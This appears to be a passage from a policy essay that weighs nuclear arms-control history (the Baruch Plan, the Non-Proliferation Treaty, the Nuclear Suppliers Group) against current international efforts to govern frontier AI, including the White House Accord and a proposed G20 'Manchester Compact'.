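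Universal talks, by contrast, have often stalled. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, and ten years later they had not agreed on a treaty. Ryan himself raises a harder example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have added one, ending years of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing verification early because it is difficult.

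The 2001 failure does not clearly support either side. It shows that a broad negotiation can collapse after years of work, but the country that ended it was the United States, a democracy that would also lead an AI coalition. A smaller group would have had the same problem, because the United States did not want to accept those inspections.

### What nuclear history supports

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. That December, ten members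 of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it was never adopted.

The failure of the Baruch Plan supports those who doubt universal talks. It also counts against Anthropic's belief that talks with a rival go best when the United States is far ahead. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own, which it tested in August 1949. Congress had meanwhile banned sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first bombs. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

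The Non-Proliferation Treaty did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together, and it took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. France and China stayed out until 1992, but nearly every country has now joined.

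President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only cause, because American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. The treaty has also failed in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, which led the IAEA to seek wider inspection powers in 1997.

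The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest parallel to allied chip controls. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries met in London to agree on export rules, and the Soviet Union was one of them. The group now has 48 members, including Russia and China. Its guidelines are not a treaty, and each member applies them under its own laws.

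Under guidelines in place since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should supply reactors and nuclear fuel to a country without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepts inspections of all its nuclear activities. This condition makes the export control a way to govern use, because buyers must let inspectors see what they do with the technology. But in 2008, under American pressure, members made an exception for India, which keeps some of its facilities closed to inspectors.

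This history partly supports starting with a small group, since a few countries drafted the treaty and a few suppliers wrote the export rules. But both groups included the main rival from the beginning. The suppliers could also rely on an existing treaty and inspectorate, and AI has neither. If chip suppliers copied the nuclear suppliers' condition, they would sell to any country that opened its large data centres to inspection. China could in principle qualify, whereas current American policy on the newest chips offers it no such route.

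### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors can measure nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. These amounts hardly change because they depend on physics, and plutonium is as hard to make in 2026 as it ever was. The compute needed to build a dangerous model, however, falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 1,000 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres.

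Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied. Most nuclear power plants run on uranium that is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment, so a country can generate nuclear power while the IAEA looks for signs of a weapons programme. AI models have no similar line between civilian and military use, so inspectors would have to examine how each model was being used, which could expose trade secrets and military plans.

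Governments built the first nuclear bombs, whereas private companies build frontier AI models and earn large revenues from them. A country lost little economically by giving up nuclear weapons, but it might fall behind in most industries if it accepted permanent limits on AI. There is also less time to act. The treaty took effect 24 years after Baruch's speech, while in September 2026 Amodei was worrying about what AI might do within 6 to 12 months.

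The comparison still partly holds despite these differences. Frontier training still needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips from a few suppliers, all of which inspectors could find and count. That gives negotiators something to verify now, though these checks will cover less of the danger as smaller systems become more capable.

### What the present alternatives require

Four efforts outside the alliances try to deal with AI's risks more directly.

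| Effort | Who takes part | What it requires by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Discussion only |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Communication, with no known limit on either side's AI |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary safety teams and outside auditors |
| Manchester Compact | Possibly the G20 | Nothing yet |

The UN dialogue has the broadest membership and perhaps the weakest position. Tanner and colleagues report that it currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel that advises it has three years. The panel's leaders made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. In a later discussion of the Geneva meeting, some participants saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI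 governance, while others found it abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser to the meeting. Chatham House argues that shared risks require at least some global governance, such as information-sharing and emergency channels between governments, but that this cannot work without the United States and its AI companies.

China and the United States have a better chance of affecting frontier AI because they have most of the compute. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The safety channel and incident hotline that followed under Trump let the two governments discuss an accident, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on what it builds. Such modest steps can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

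The White House Accord, which Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026, applies to the laboratories that do most frontier development. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are unusually concrete, but the commitments are voluntary, and foreign governments have no role in enforcing them.

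Outside auditors may also be less independent than they sound. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this problem in September about Amodei's similar proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that the government requires bank supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Industry-paid evaluators might hope for better-paid jobs at the companies they examine, and Karpf compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. The objection applies to the Accord unless Washington gives the auditors legal powers or pays them itself.

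The newest proposal came from Britain on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, so the plan follows the nuclear precedent of including rivals from the start. Agreement might also be easier than at the UN because far fewer governments would be involved.

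The members have not agreed on a text, and a promise to keep humans in control could mean very different things until someone defines it. Hegseth and Amodei would probably both sign such a promise and still disagree about when a weapon may choose its own target. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may ask other governments to accept independent checks before its own Parliament requires them.
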